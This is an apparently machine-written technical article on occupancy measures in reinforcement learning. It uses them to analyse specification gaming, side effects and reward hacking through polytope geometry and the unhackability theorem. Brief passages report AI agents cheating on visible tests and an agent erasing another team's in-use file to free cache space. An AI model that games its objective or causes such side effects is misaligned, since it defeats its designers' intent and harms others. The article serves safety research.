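# Occupancy measures and what they show about specification gaming and side effects

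## What is an occupancy measure, and why does it make the set of policies convex?

An occupancy measure describes an agent's behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each possible situation taking each available action. Operations researchers arrived at the idea around 1960 while working on problems such as inventory control. It is now standard in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. AI safety researchers use it to study two old concerns, that agents will exploit a badly written objective and that they will do damage on the way to their goal. Both can be studied as questions of geometry by representing a behaviour as a point in space and an objective as a direction.

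### States, rewards and what goes wrong with them

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A (both finite here), a distribution ρ over starting states, and the probability P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

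Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. The return of this sequence is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The reward function R that ends up in the code is rarely quite what its designer wants. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the stand-in that the agent optimises. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 cases in *Specification gaming*. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the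 red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that passing the visible software tests was enough for acceptance, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. When the objective is a reward function, and proxy return rises while true return falls, specification gaming is usually called reward hacking.

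A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the stated objective does not penalize. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends on the box alone, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room contains many other things the robot could break. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective about one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so an agent pursuing it will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain.

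*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a recent case from tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. The task was to make room in a shared build cache, and the agent did so by erasing a file of 9,100 MB that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts the deletion as reward hacking, but it is also a side effect, so the two categories overlap.

### Counting time

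A policy is a table of action probabilities, and the table is awkward to reason about, because the effect of one entry depends on all the others. An action with probability 0.01 may hardly matter, or it may settle everything, depending on how often the agent reaches that state and on what follows. The occupancy measure has this bookkeeping built in. For a policy π it is

μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

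where t runs from 0 upwards and P(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at time t. The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to 1, so μ_π is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. "Share of discounted time" is a fair gloss, with early steps weighing more than late ones.

More concretely, if the run ends with probability 1−γ after every step, then μ_π(s,a) is the probability that the agent's last act is to take action a in state s. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains the measure this way. Many papers leave out the factor (1−γ), so their entries add up to 1/(1−γ) and the geometry is the same at a larger scale.

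The definition throws information away. It sums over time, so it keeps no record of the order in which things happened. Expected return survives the loss:

(1−γ) E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t)]
= (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) R(s,a)
= Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) R(s,a).

The second line writes each expected reward as probability times reward. The third swaps the order of the sums, which is valid because the rewards are bounded and discounting makes the series converge. The factor (1−γ) puts the return on the scale of a single reward and does not change how policies rank. From here on, J_R(π) stands for this rescaled return, so J_R(π) = Σ μ_π(s,a) R(s,a), or μ_π·R for short.

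In that formula, the environment and the policy appear only in μ_π, and the designer's wishes appear only in R. The formula is also linear in μ_π, so an occupancy measure halfway between two others has a return halfway between theirs. This holds for every reward function, whether proxy or true.

### A world with one vase

A two-state MDP, loosely based on the vase example of Amodei and colleagues, illustrates all of this with numbers. The states are I, for "vase intact", and B, for "vase broken". The robot starts in I and makes one trip per time step. In I it can go around the vase and stay in I, or go through, which breaks the vase and puts the robot in B permanently. In B it has no choices to make. The discount factor is 0.9.

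The proxy reward is 0.5 for going around and 1 otherwise, since the direct route is quicker and stays clear once the vase is gone. The true reward is the same except in B, where it is 0.2. The trip that breaks the vase still earns a true reward of 1, so the designer's loss comes from having a broken vase in the room on every later trip.

Suppose the robot goes through with probability p on each trip while the vase is intact. The vase is still intact at time t with probability (1−p)^t, and summing the series gives the whole occupancy measure.

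| p | I, around | I, through | B | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.474 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

As p goes up, proxy return rises and true return falls, so this is reward hacking through a side effect. The table also shows that action probabilities are a poor guide to what a policy does. A robot that goes around the vase 99 times in 100 still spends 8% of its discounted time with a broken vase, and at p = 0.1 the figure is 47%. Breakage is permanent, so small chances of it add up over time. The effect is larger when γ gives later steps more weight. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, the policy with p = 0.01 has a broken vase for half of its discounted time.

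All five rows lie on one straight line. Writing each measure as a triple in the order of the columns, every policy in this world sits a fraction t of the way from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0.9), where

t = p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Here t is a position on the line, not a time. Proxy return is 0.5 + 0.5t and true return is 0.5 − 0.22t, so both are linear in t. Both curve sharply as functions of p, and more than half of the total fall in true return occurs by p = 0.1.

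### The flow equations

Many distributions over state-action pairs are not the occupancy measure of any policy. In the vase world, for example, the robot can't spend all of its time in B, because it starts in I. In general, an agent can be in a state only if the run starts there or its previous action led there.

To turn that into an equation, add up μ_π(s,a) over actions, which gives the share of discounted time in s, namely (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s). The t = 0 term is (1−γ)ρ(s). For every later time, P(s_t = s) is the sum, over all previous states s' and actions a', of the probability of having been at (s',a') one step earlier times P(s|s',a'). Take one factor of γ outside, shift the time index back by one, and what remains inside the sum is μ_π(s',a') itself. So for every state s,

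Σ_a μ(s,a) = (1−γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') μ(s',a').

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this flow conservation, meaning that the discounted rate at which the process enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves. Each state has one equation, which is linear in μ and doesn't involve the policy. Adding the equations shows that the entries of μ sum to 1, so that condition doesn't have to be imposed separately.

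In the vase world, the equation for B is μ(B) = 0.9 μ(I, through) + 0.9 μ(B), which simplifies to μ(B) = 9 μ(I, through). Under any policy, each unit of time spent breaking the vase leads to nine units with the vase broken. The solutions to this equation and the equation for I are exactly the points on the line segment above.

Does every non-negative solution of these equations come from some policy? It does, and the policy is easy to find:

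π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_a' μ(s,a').

This is the fraction of the time in s that the agent spends taking a. If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits s, and the policy can choose any action there. Substituting the recovered policy into the flow equations shows that its occupancy measure is μ. The equations then involve only the state shares, and for γ below 1 they have a single solution, so the state shares of μ must be the ones the policy generates.

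Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, mistakenly print this formula with an extra (1−γ) in the numerator. Any common scale cancels in the division, and at γ = 0.9 the extra factor would make the action probabilities in each state add up to 0.1 instead of 1. Their proofs do not rely on it. Milosevic and Scherf give the formula without the extra factor, as do Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*.

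### Mixing policies

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set Ω of achievable occupancy measures is convex because, if two measures satisfy the same linear equations and have no negative entries, the same is true of any weighted average of them. Linear equations and inequalities define Ω, and no entry of a measure can exceed 1, so Ω is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Karwowski and colleagues give its dimension as at most |S|(|A|−1), because the last action probability in each state follows from the others. In the vase world, only state I offers a choice, between two actions, so Ω is one-dimensional.

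The tables of action probabilities already form a convex set, since the average of two such tables is another, but return is not linear on that set. The set of occupancy measures is also convex, and return is linear on it. However, averaging two policies' occupancy measures is generally not equivalent to averaging their action probabilities.

Averaging the action probabilities of the robot that always goes around and the robot that always goes through gives p = 0.5. This robot tosses a coin on every trip, and the vase is in pieces for 82% of discounted time. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), with the vase in pieces for 45% of discounted time. This second average describes a robot that tosses a coin once, before its first trip, and follows the chosen policy forever. The vase is never in danger in half of that robot's runs, but if the robot tosses a coin on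 every trip, the vase survives ten trips in only about one run in a thousand.

The recovery formula turns the one-off coin toss into an ordinary policy under which the robot goes through with probability 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11, or about 0.09, on each trip. This is far below 0.5 because mixing occupancy measures weights each policy's action probabilities in a state by the share of time that policy spends there. The cautious robot spends all of its time in I and the reckless one spends a tenth of its time there, so the cautious policy gets ten times as much weight in I.

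A memoryless policy can have the same occupancy measure as a robot that has to remember how its coin landed. This is because the derivation of the flow equations used only the Markov property of the environment and did not assume that the agent is memoryless. Policies that depend on the whole history therefore satisfy the same equations and add no new points to Ω.

Colaço Carr and colleagues state the corresponding result for long-run averages without discounting, but their version requires every deterministic policy to eventually settle into a single recurring set of states, wherever it starts. The vase world breaks that condition, since a robot that always goes around stays in I if it starts in I and in B if it starts in B. Convexity does fail in the undiscounted vase world, so the convexity of Ω depends partly on γ being less than 1. Without discounting, any p above zero means that the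 vase is broken for essentially all of the long run, so memoryless policies reach only two points, "always intact" and "always broken", and nothing in between.

### The corners are the deterministic policies

A corner of a polytope is a point that is not an average of two other points in it. In the vase world, the corners are the two ends of the segment, which come from the deterministic policies "always around" and "always through". Likewise, in every finite discounted MDP, the corners of Ω are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

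*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves one direction by showing that the measure of a deterministic policy cannot be an average of two different measures. Suppose it is an average of two measures. Entries cannot be negative, so wherever the average is zero, both measures are zero as well. Their policies must then take the same single action in every state they visit, so the two measures are the same.

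For the other direction, Karwowski and colleagues write the measure μ of a randomising policy as a weighted average of deterministic policies' measures. They pick a deterministic policy that takes only actions with positive weight in μ. From μ they subtract the largest multiple of that policy's measure that leaves no entry negative, which brings at least one entry to zero. They then rescale the remainder to sum to 1. It still satisfies the flow equations and uses at least one fewer action. They repeat these steps until no state has more than one action left. Since the original μ is a weighted average of deterministic policies' measures, it is not a corner unless its own policy is deterministic.

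Counting equations gives a quicker argument. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses it for undiscounted costs, and the arithmetic is the same with discounting. An occupancy measure has |S||A| unknown entries and must satisfy |S| independent equations. Fixing a single point therefore requires at least |S|(|A|−1) entries to be zero, which leaves at most |S| nonzero. If the agent visits every state, each state has exactly one nonzero entry, so the policy is deterministic.

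### Optimising a reward is a linear programme

Finding the best policy for a reward R now means maximising Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a) over all non-negative μ that satisfy the flow equations. This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints are all linear, and standard software can solve it. Geometrically, R is a direction, and an optimal μ is a point of Ω that lies furthest in that direction. Because Ω is a polytope, at least one corner is always among the furthest points, which is why some deterministic policy is always optimal. Ties can make a whole edge or face optimal.

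In the vase world, the proxy reward is highest at t = 1 and the true reward is highest at t = 0. A small change in a reward usually leaves the optimal corner unchanged, but when the optimum does move, it jumps to another corner.

The equations also matter for computation. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, far too many to list. An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion, but its linear programme has only 80 unknowns and 20 equations.

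The method is older than reinforcement learning. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959), Manne's unknowns were the joint probabilities x_ij that a process without an end date is in state i while the decision-maker takes decision j. These are occupancy measures without discounting. The published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrated the method with an inventory control problem. Manne thought it might be an efficient alternative to dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. He also found the close relation between two traditionally separate fields interesting, whether or not it saved computation. D'Epenoux introduced the discounted version of the method in 1960.

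### Linear and convex objectives

An objective is linear if it has the form Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a) for some fixed R. Some reasonable goals can't be written this way. If a designer wants an agent to explore, spreading its time as evenly as the environment allows, the natural objective is the entropy of the occupancy measure, −Σ μ(s,a) log μ(s,a), which is larger when the time is spread more evenly. No fixed table of rewards captures this goal, because the value of one more visit depends on how much time the agent already spends there. Milosevic and Scherf write the implied reward as −(log μ_π(s,a) + 1), which changes whenever the policy does.

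Entropy is a concave (dome-shaped) function of μ, so any local maximum over a convex set is also a global one. Goals with this property are called convex objectives because maximising a concave function is equivalent to minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) one. Examples include imitating an expert by matching the expert's occupancy measure and staying close to the occupancy measure of a trusted base policy. The guarantee does not hold for maximising a convex function. For example, an agent that tries to get as far as possible from a given measure can get stuck at a local maximum when a higher one exists elsewhere.

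With a convex objective, the optimum no longer has to be at a corner. In the vase world, entropy is greatest at t ≈ 0.58, inside the segment, where the policy goes through with probability about 0.12 on each trip. So an optimal policy may have to randomise. Dynamic programming also fails, because it needs a reward for each step that stays fixed while the policy improves. Milosevic and Scherf note that, for the same reason, Q-learning, a widely used algorithm built on Bellman's equation, does not work unmodified. The linear problem can still be used locally. One takes the slope of the objective at the current occupancy measure, treats it as a reward function, moves the policy a limited distance towards higher return, and then recomputes the slope.

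## Can any proxy reward be safe to optimise without limit?

In the vase world, proxy return rises along the line segment and true return falls, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Few proxies are that bad. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined a proxy that leaves out some of what matters but never rewards the agent for making things worse. They proved that no such proxy exists if the agent is free to randomise its actions.

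### Hackable pairs of rewards

Two reward functions R_1 and R_2 are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π').

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy π in the set to another policy π' raises one return and lowers the other. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to policies that differ in true return.

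An unhackable pair is uninteresting if the two rewards are equivalent or if either one is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, in which case the proxy is as good as the true reward. A reward is trivial if all policies get the same return, so the agent has nothing to optimise. The open question was whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

The definition doesn't mention training. Reinforcement learning is hard to predict, so Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds whatever route the optimiser takes. In one experiment they mention, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

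### A robot with three rooms to clean

The main example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. It has eight deterministic policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean, and its return is the total value of the rooms it cleans. The table lists the room values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 on the proxy, but loses by 1 to 2 on true value |
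| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The kitchen is worth no more than either room that the proxy counts |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Cleaning more rooms always gives more true value |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1 on the proxy, but lose by 2.5 to 3 on true value |

Raising the kitchen's true value from 2 to 3 is enough to make a safe proxy hackable. Even for this tiny environment, the appendix to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives no simple rule for what a designer can leave out of the proxy, so the designer has to compare the sets of rooms.

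The third row is also what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification, meaning that the proxy reverses no ranking in the true reward, keeps every tie and adds at least one. With true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, all eight policies have different true returns, and the proxy merges them into four levels by counting rooms. The second row is unhackable but not a simplification, because cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen have the same true return but different proxy returns.

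If the eight policies are the corners of a cube, ignoring the attic flattens the cube into a square. This is a simplification when the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms are worth 2 and 4, because the attic can never outweigh a difference in the other two.

All of this assumes that the robot's policy is deterministic. In the third row, a robot that cleans only the attic has a higher proxy return than one that cleans only the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing (1 against 0.9), but a lower true return (1 against 1.8). The proxy was safe only because there were gaps between the deterministic policies' returns, and randomised policies can have returns that fall in those gaps.

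### The theorem and why it holds

The theorem applies to every finite environment in which all states are reachable. If two rewards are unhackable over all memoryless policies, including those that randomise, they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

In general, two functions may not be equivalent even if they never put two inputs in opposite orders. Skalse's later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives the example of tanh, an S-shaped curve that always rises, and ReLU, which is 0 for negative inputs and equal to its input otherwise. These are not equivalent because ReLU gives all negative inputs the same value, while tanh ranks them. Rewards have no such pairs because return is linear on a convex set.

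The proof starts from the difference in return between two policies, (μ_π' − μ_π)·R. The vectors μ_π' − μ_π all lie in the linear space of directions in which one can move within the polytope Ω, called here the span of Ω. The part of a reward vector perpendicular to the span adds nothing to any difference in return, so only the reward's projection onto the span, written r, affects how policies rank. A reward is trivial if r is zero, and two rewards with projections r_1 and r_2 are equivalent if r_1 is a positive multiple of r_2.

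Now suppose that r_1 and r_2 are both nonzero and point in different directions. Rescale them to unit vectors u_1 and u_2, and let d = u_1 − u_2. The product of two different unit vectors is less than 1, so

d·u_1 = 1 − u_1·u_2 > 0 and d·u_2 = u_1·u_2 − 1 < 0.

A step in direction d therefore raises the return under R_1 and lowers it under R_2.

The step also has to stay inside Ω. If the starting policy gives every action nonzero probability in every state, all entries of its occupancy measure are positive, and a short enough step keeps them positive. The flow equations still hold because d lies in the span. So the new point is the occupancy measure of some policy, which forms a hackable pair with the starting policy. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result by comparing the two rewards' surfaces of equal return.

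In the vase world the span has only one dimension, so a nonzero projection can point in only two directions. Every non-trivial reward is therefore equivalent either to the true reward or to its reverse.

### Reward differences that do not matter

The perpendicular part of a reward has a simple description. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the reward, where s' is the next state. This is potential shaping. Multiplying each state's flow equation by Φ(s) and adding them all up gives

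Σ μ_π(s,a) (γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) = −(1−γ) Σ ρ(s)Φ(s).

The right-hand side is the same for every policy, so shaping shifts all returns by the same amount and preserves their order. Shaping terms fill the whole perpendicular part, because there are |S| potential values to choose, one per state, and the span takes up |S|(|A|−1) of the |S||A| dimensions, leaving |S|. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write the flow equations as a single matrix equation, and the rows of that matrix generate the shaping terms.

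Shaping can look like a safety measure without changing how policies rank. Suppose the designer of the vase robot penalises it 0.9 for breaking the vase, then rewards it 0.1 on every later trip. With γ = 0.9, the later rewards exactly cancel the penalty, whatever the robot does, because this is shaping with a potential of −1 for a broken vase and 0 for an intact one. A penalty without the later rewards changes the ranking only if it exceeds 5.

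Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes the length of its projection but not its direction, so it doesn't affect the order of policies either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that two rewards order all policies identically if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and, for rewards that depend on the next state, a redistribution among next states that keeps the expected reward the same. Writing rewards as R(s,a) removes the last of these.

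The ordinary distance between two reward vectors is therefore a poor measure of how well they agree. Multiplying a reward by a thousand moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward is also close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. The STARC metrics remove differences due to shaping and scale before measuring the distance.

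### Looking at fewer policies

The proof still works if we require the proxy to be safe only among policies that already do well on it. This weaker requirement is meant to leave out policies such as cleaning only the attic, which does poorly on both rewards and which a competent learner would not end up with. The policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return form a region like the tip cut off a pyramid. The tip is a smaller pyramid, with an interior and all the same directions to move in, so the proof applies inside it.

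The cleaning robot shows this when the three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2 and the proxy counts the rooms cleaned. The best proxy return is 3. A robot that cleans everything but skips the attic 10% of the time has a proxy return of 2.9 and a true return of 4.4. One that instead skips the kitchen 9% of the time has a proxy return of 2.91 and a true return of 4.32. Both are within 0.1 of the best proxy return, but the second robot has the higher proxy return and the lower true return.

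The same argument covers any set that contains a small ball of policies, such as all nearly deterministic policies or all policies close to a trusted base policy. The reversals inside a small set are small, but the definition includes reversals of any size.

Finite sets are different because a policy may have no others close to it in the set. Suppose no two policies in the set tie under the true reward R_1, and we gradually rotate R_1 until it points the opposite way. The ranking of every pair of policies must reverse, and since returns change continuously, each pair must tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie reverses no rankings, but it is not equivalent to R_1 because it ties policies that R_1 does not. The two rewards are therefore an unhackable pair.

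The turn must avoid trivial rewards, under which all the policies tie. Skalse and colleagues thought this was possible whenever at least two policies in the set had different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the occupancy measures don't all lie on one line. They do in the vase world if we compare only its two deterministic policies, so any nontrivial reward there either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The correction is minor, since few interesting sets of policies have occupancy measures that all lie on one line.

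Even with finitely many policies, a designer can't freely choose which distinctions between them to drop. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. For one of those 12 rankings, a simplification can make the bottom two policies tie, but no simplification can make the middle two tie without making all four tie.

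In a summary, Skalse concedes that the result for finite sets is unlikely to help much in practice. The unhackable proxy it provides is essentially the true reward with a small perturbation, so building one requires knowing the true reward nearly completely. Many learning algorithms also randomise while they explore, so their policies fall outside the set of deterministic policies.

### Planning with a wrong model

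Some agents plan using a learned model of their environment, which can be wrong in the same way as a reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if, with the reward held fixed, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves a theorem that matches the one for rewards. On any set of policies that contains a small ball, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

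The proof has to be different because return is not linear in the transition probabilities. It compares gradients, the directions in which a small change to the action probabilities raises return fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the ball, the models must rank all policies identically. The argument also gives a second proof of the theorem for rewards. But for finite sets of policies, the paper found no counterpart to the guarantee that a non-trivial safe pair exists.

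The paper also bounds the size of the reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any event one step ahead is off by at most 0.01. On the rescaled returns used here, with γ = 0.9, a policy that scores more than 0.083 higher than another under the model cannot score more than 0.083 lower in reality. For γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.50. These limits match the shares of time that the vase robot spends with a broken vase when it goes through with probability 0.01, because in the paper's worst case an error of one percentage point also leads to a state that the agent can never leave.

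### Is the definition too strict?

Almost every proxy that people find useful is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which defines reward hacking through the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under a trusted policy, calls the requirement for unhackability "clearly too restrictive". The last row of the cleaning table supports this. The proxy in that row is hackable even among deterministic policies, but a robot that fully optimises it cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy under the true reward.

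Some imperfect proxies are safe to optimise all the way to the optimum, namely those whose optimal policies are also optimal for the true reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition along these lines, which counts only reversals that involve the proxy's own optimum. They study language models trained on a sum of rewards, such as one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer.

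In the simplest version of the model, no answer can earn both points. One action always earns the point for brevity, and the other earns the point for correctness with probability ρ < 1, so the short answer has the higher expected summed reward. Whether choosing it is hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, it is hacking only when ρ is above 1/9, because below that the short answer is the better choice.

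This narrower test also has weaknesses. Passing it requires knowing the optimum of the true reward, and real training usually stops short of any optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a proxy error that can do harm during training even though it leaves the optimum unchanged. If a bad output gets a proxy reward above the starting policy's average but below the best output's, training that improves the policy in small steps can stall near the bad output. The harm from a misranking therefore depends on where training starts.

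Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it treats the proxy and true rewards alike. A complex behaviour with low proxy return and high true return makes the pair hackable, but it poses no danger because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change. Simple behaviours with low proxy return and high true return are more worrying, because an agent may learn them early, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon them as training continues.

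They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. The weighting would need a theory of which policies training visits, which the occupancy polytope alone doesn't supply. They also stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. Karwowski and colleagues found that true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments with imperfect proxies in small environments.

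### What the theorem still rules out

Nobody can certify an imperfect reward function as safe without considering which optimiser will use it and when that optimiser will stop. This matters most for rewards that describe a narrow task and leave out the designer's wider values. Such a reward and one that captures those values are a hackable pair unless they rank every policy the same way. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions. That caution seems right, because the theorem shows only that a harmful step exists, and an optimiser may never take it.

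*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in a different model. In that model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also finds that maximising a suitable proxy can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

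A guarantee therefore requires limits on the policies or the optimisation, or it has to be weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee, that the optimal policy for its repaired proxy does no worse on the true reward than a chosen reference policy. Skalse and colleagues consider reward models learned from human feedback almost certainly hackable, and recommend training the policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

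## Why does optimising a proxy first help and then hurt?

If a proxy is hackable, some change of policy raises proxy return and lowers true return, but an optimiser may never make that change. Karwowski and colleagues study which changes an optimiser makes, and in what order. They start from Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this usually means that true return rises along with proxy return for a while, then falls as training continues. They attribute this pattern to the shape of the occupancy polytope Ω. Early on, the optimiser is inside Ω and can move directly towards higher proxy return. Later it reaches the boundary and has to change direction.

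### The angle between two rewards

Only a reward's projection onto the span of Ω affects how it ranks policies. Write r_0 for the projected true reward and r_1 for the projected proxy. The projected angle θ between the two rewards is given by

cos θ = r_0·r_1 / (‖r_0‖ ‖r_1‖),

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. At 0° the rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180° they rank them in opposite orders. Shaping and positive scaling leave the angle unchanged.

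Moving a distance x through Ω in the direction of r_1 raises proxy return by x‖r_1‖ and true return by x‖r_0‖ cos θ. So if θ is below 90°, any such move also raises true return.

Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises proxy return fastest per unit of distance in Ω. Inside Ω, that direction is r_1. On the boundary, at least one action's share of time is zero and can't fall further, so r_1 may point out of Ω. When it does, the path follows a face of the polytope, in the direction of r_1's projection onto that face. It turns again at each new face until no allowed direction raises proxy return. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path because it resembles gradient ascent, though this is far from obvious for neural networks.

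### A triangle with one turn

The smallest example in which optimising the proxy first helps and then hurts has one state and three actions. Since the state never changes, the occupancy measure is the three action probabilities, and Ω is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always take the same action. Suppose the proxy reward is (0, 0.8, 1), the true reward is (0, 1, 0.2), and optimisation starts from the uniform policy.

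Projecting a reward here means subtracting its average, which gives r_1 = (−0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and r_0 = (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2). Both have length 0.748 and their dot product is 0.28, so cos θ = 0.5 and the angle between them is 60°.

| Point on the path | Action shares | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Turn | (0, 0.444, 0.556) | 0.911 | 0.556 |
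| End | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

On the first leg, the shares change in proportion to r_1. Action 1's share falls and the other two rise, which increases both returns because action 1 has the lowest reward under both functions. Once action 1's share reaches zero, the only way to raise proxy return is to replace action 2 with action 3. Each unit of share moved from action 2 to action 3 adds 0.2 to proxy return and subtracts 0.8 from true return. The second leg adds the last 0.089 of proxy return but loses more than twice the true return gained on the first leg.

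### Why the risk grows with each turn

Let α be the angle between the path's current direction and r_1. Proxy return rises at a rate of ‖r_1‖ cos α per unit of distance, and this rate never increases along the path. To see why, suppose one leg of the path were steeper than the leg before it. A straight line from the start of the earlier leg to the end of the later one would then climb faster than the earlier leg. Because Ω is convex, that line lies inside Ω, so steepest ascent would have followed it instead of the earlier leg.

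So α can only grow, and in the triangle it goes from 0° to 79°. True return can fall only when the path's direction makes an angle of more than 90° with r_0, which requires α + θ to exceed 90°. While α is zero, optimising any proxy with θ below 90° cannot lower true return. As α grows, smaller disagreements between the rewards can lower it, which is why Karwowski and colleagues expect more trouble the longer optimisation goes on.

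This is a risk, not a certainty, and true return can recover after it falls. Suppose the robot with three rooms visits each room equally often and starts by cleaning each with probability 0.5. The proxy values are 3 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 1 for the kitchen. The true values are 1, −1 and 1, because someone is asleep in the bedroom. Ω is a cube, and under steepest ascent the probability of cleaning reaches 1 first for the attic, then for the bedroom, then for the kitchen. True return rises from 0.5 to 0.833 in the first stage, falls to 0.75 in the second and rises to 1 in the third. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, given some regularity conditions, true reward has at most one interior peak or trough when a single setting controls how hard a policy pursues the proxy. That guarantee does not extend to steepest ascent through a polytope.

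### How often true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues ran a large experiment on small environments to see how often optimising a proxy first helps and then hurts. They used grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and branching trees. They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set between 10% and 90% of the reward entries to zero. For each environment they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions.

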